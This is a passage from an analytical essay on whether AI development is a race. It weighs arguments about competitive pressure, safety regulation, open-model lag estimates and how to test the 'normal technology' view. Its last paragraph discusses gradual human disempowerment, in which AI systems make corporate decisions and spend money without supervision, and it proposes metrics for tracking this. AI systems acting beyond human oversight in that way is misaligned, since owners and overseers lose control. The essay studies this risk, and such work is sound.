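The White House's July 2025 AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", made global dominance its goal. Arbel and Tokson also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". If the first country to build some future system would permanently dominate the others, nearly any delay would be dangerous.

Arbel and Tokson reply that competition in AI has no finish line. A country that gets ahead has to keep its lead, its discoveries leak to rivals, and customers can switch to another model if it is cheaper or more reliable. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips gave their makers decades-long leads, but those leads depended on manufacturing skills that are hard for outsiders to copy. Talk of a race may also help to create one, since each side sees the other's investment as a threat.

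These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will win permanently, but they don't show that deployment pressure is weak. Cochrane's farmers could not win permanently either, and they had to keep adopting new methods for as long as they farmed. Arbel and Tokson expect normal competitive pressure to continue. They object to using an imagined final victory as a reason to abandon safety rules that governments apply to other products.

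Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that companies may compete by neglecting safety. They point to nineteenth-century steamboats and meatpacking plants, where regulation eventually made companies bear more of the cost of accidents. They add that caution can help companies compete in AI too. Uber sold its self-driving car programme after a fatal accident and General Motors closed its robotaxi business after another serious one, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. But passengers and city governments can see a crash more easily than a chatbot's customers can see careless testing. Their argument excludes military AI, so it is not a reply to Hegseth.

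In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, in "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", they and the forecasters behind a scenario of very rapid AI progress agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. The two groups still disagreed about how likely that was.

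Tracking the gap between the leading company and its followers could show which of these views is closer to the truth. If leads compound, the gap should widen with each generation of models, and the leader's research should speed up more than its followers' research does. If knowledge leaks as quickly as Arbel and Tokson think, followers should keep closing the gap even when the leader accelerates.

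Epoch estimated that open models lagged by three months from 2023 to October 2025 and by four months in early 2026. That change is too small to show whether they are falling further behind. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If capability doubles every year, a four-month lead puts the leader 26% ahead, but if it doubles every four months, the same lead puts the leader 100% ahead. Researchers need to track both measures, preferably with private tests and access to models that companies have not released.

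The normal-technology view predicts that most firms will take years to reorganise around AI even when the models can already do the work. This view would be hard to defend if adoption and profits rose sharply within a year or two of a new capability, especially in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. It would also be hard to defend if AI research kept accelerating after people had stopped doing most of it.

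The most useful evidence on gradual disempowerment would come from organisations that try to restore human control. If companies that brought back human review regularly lost customers to companies that didn't, the competitive part of the argument would look much stronger. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. A rise in either would not by itself prove that people had lost influence, because an owner may delegate thousands of purchases and still be able to cancel them all.
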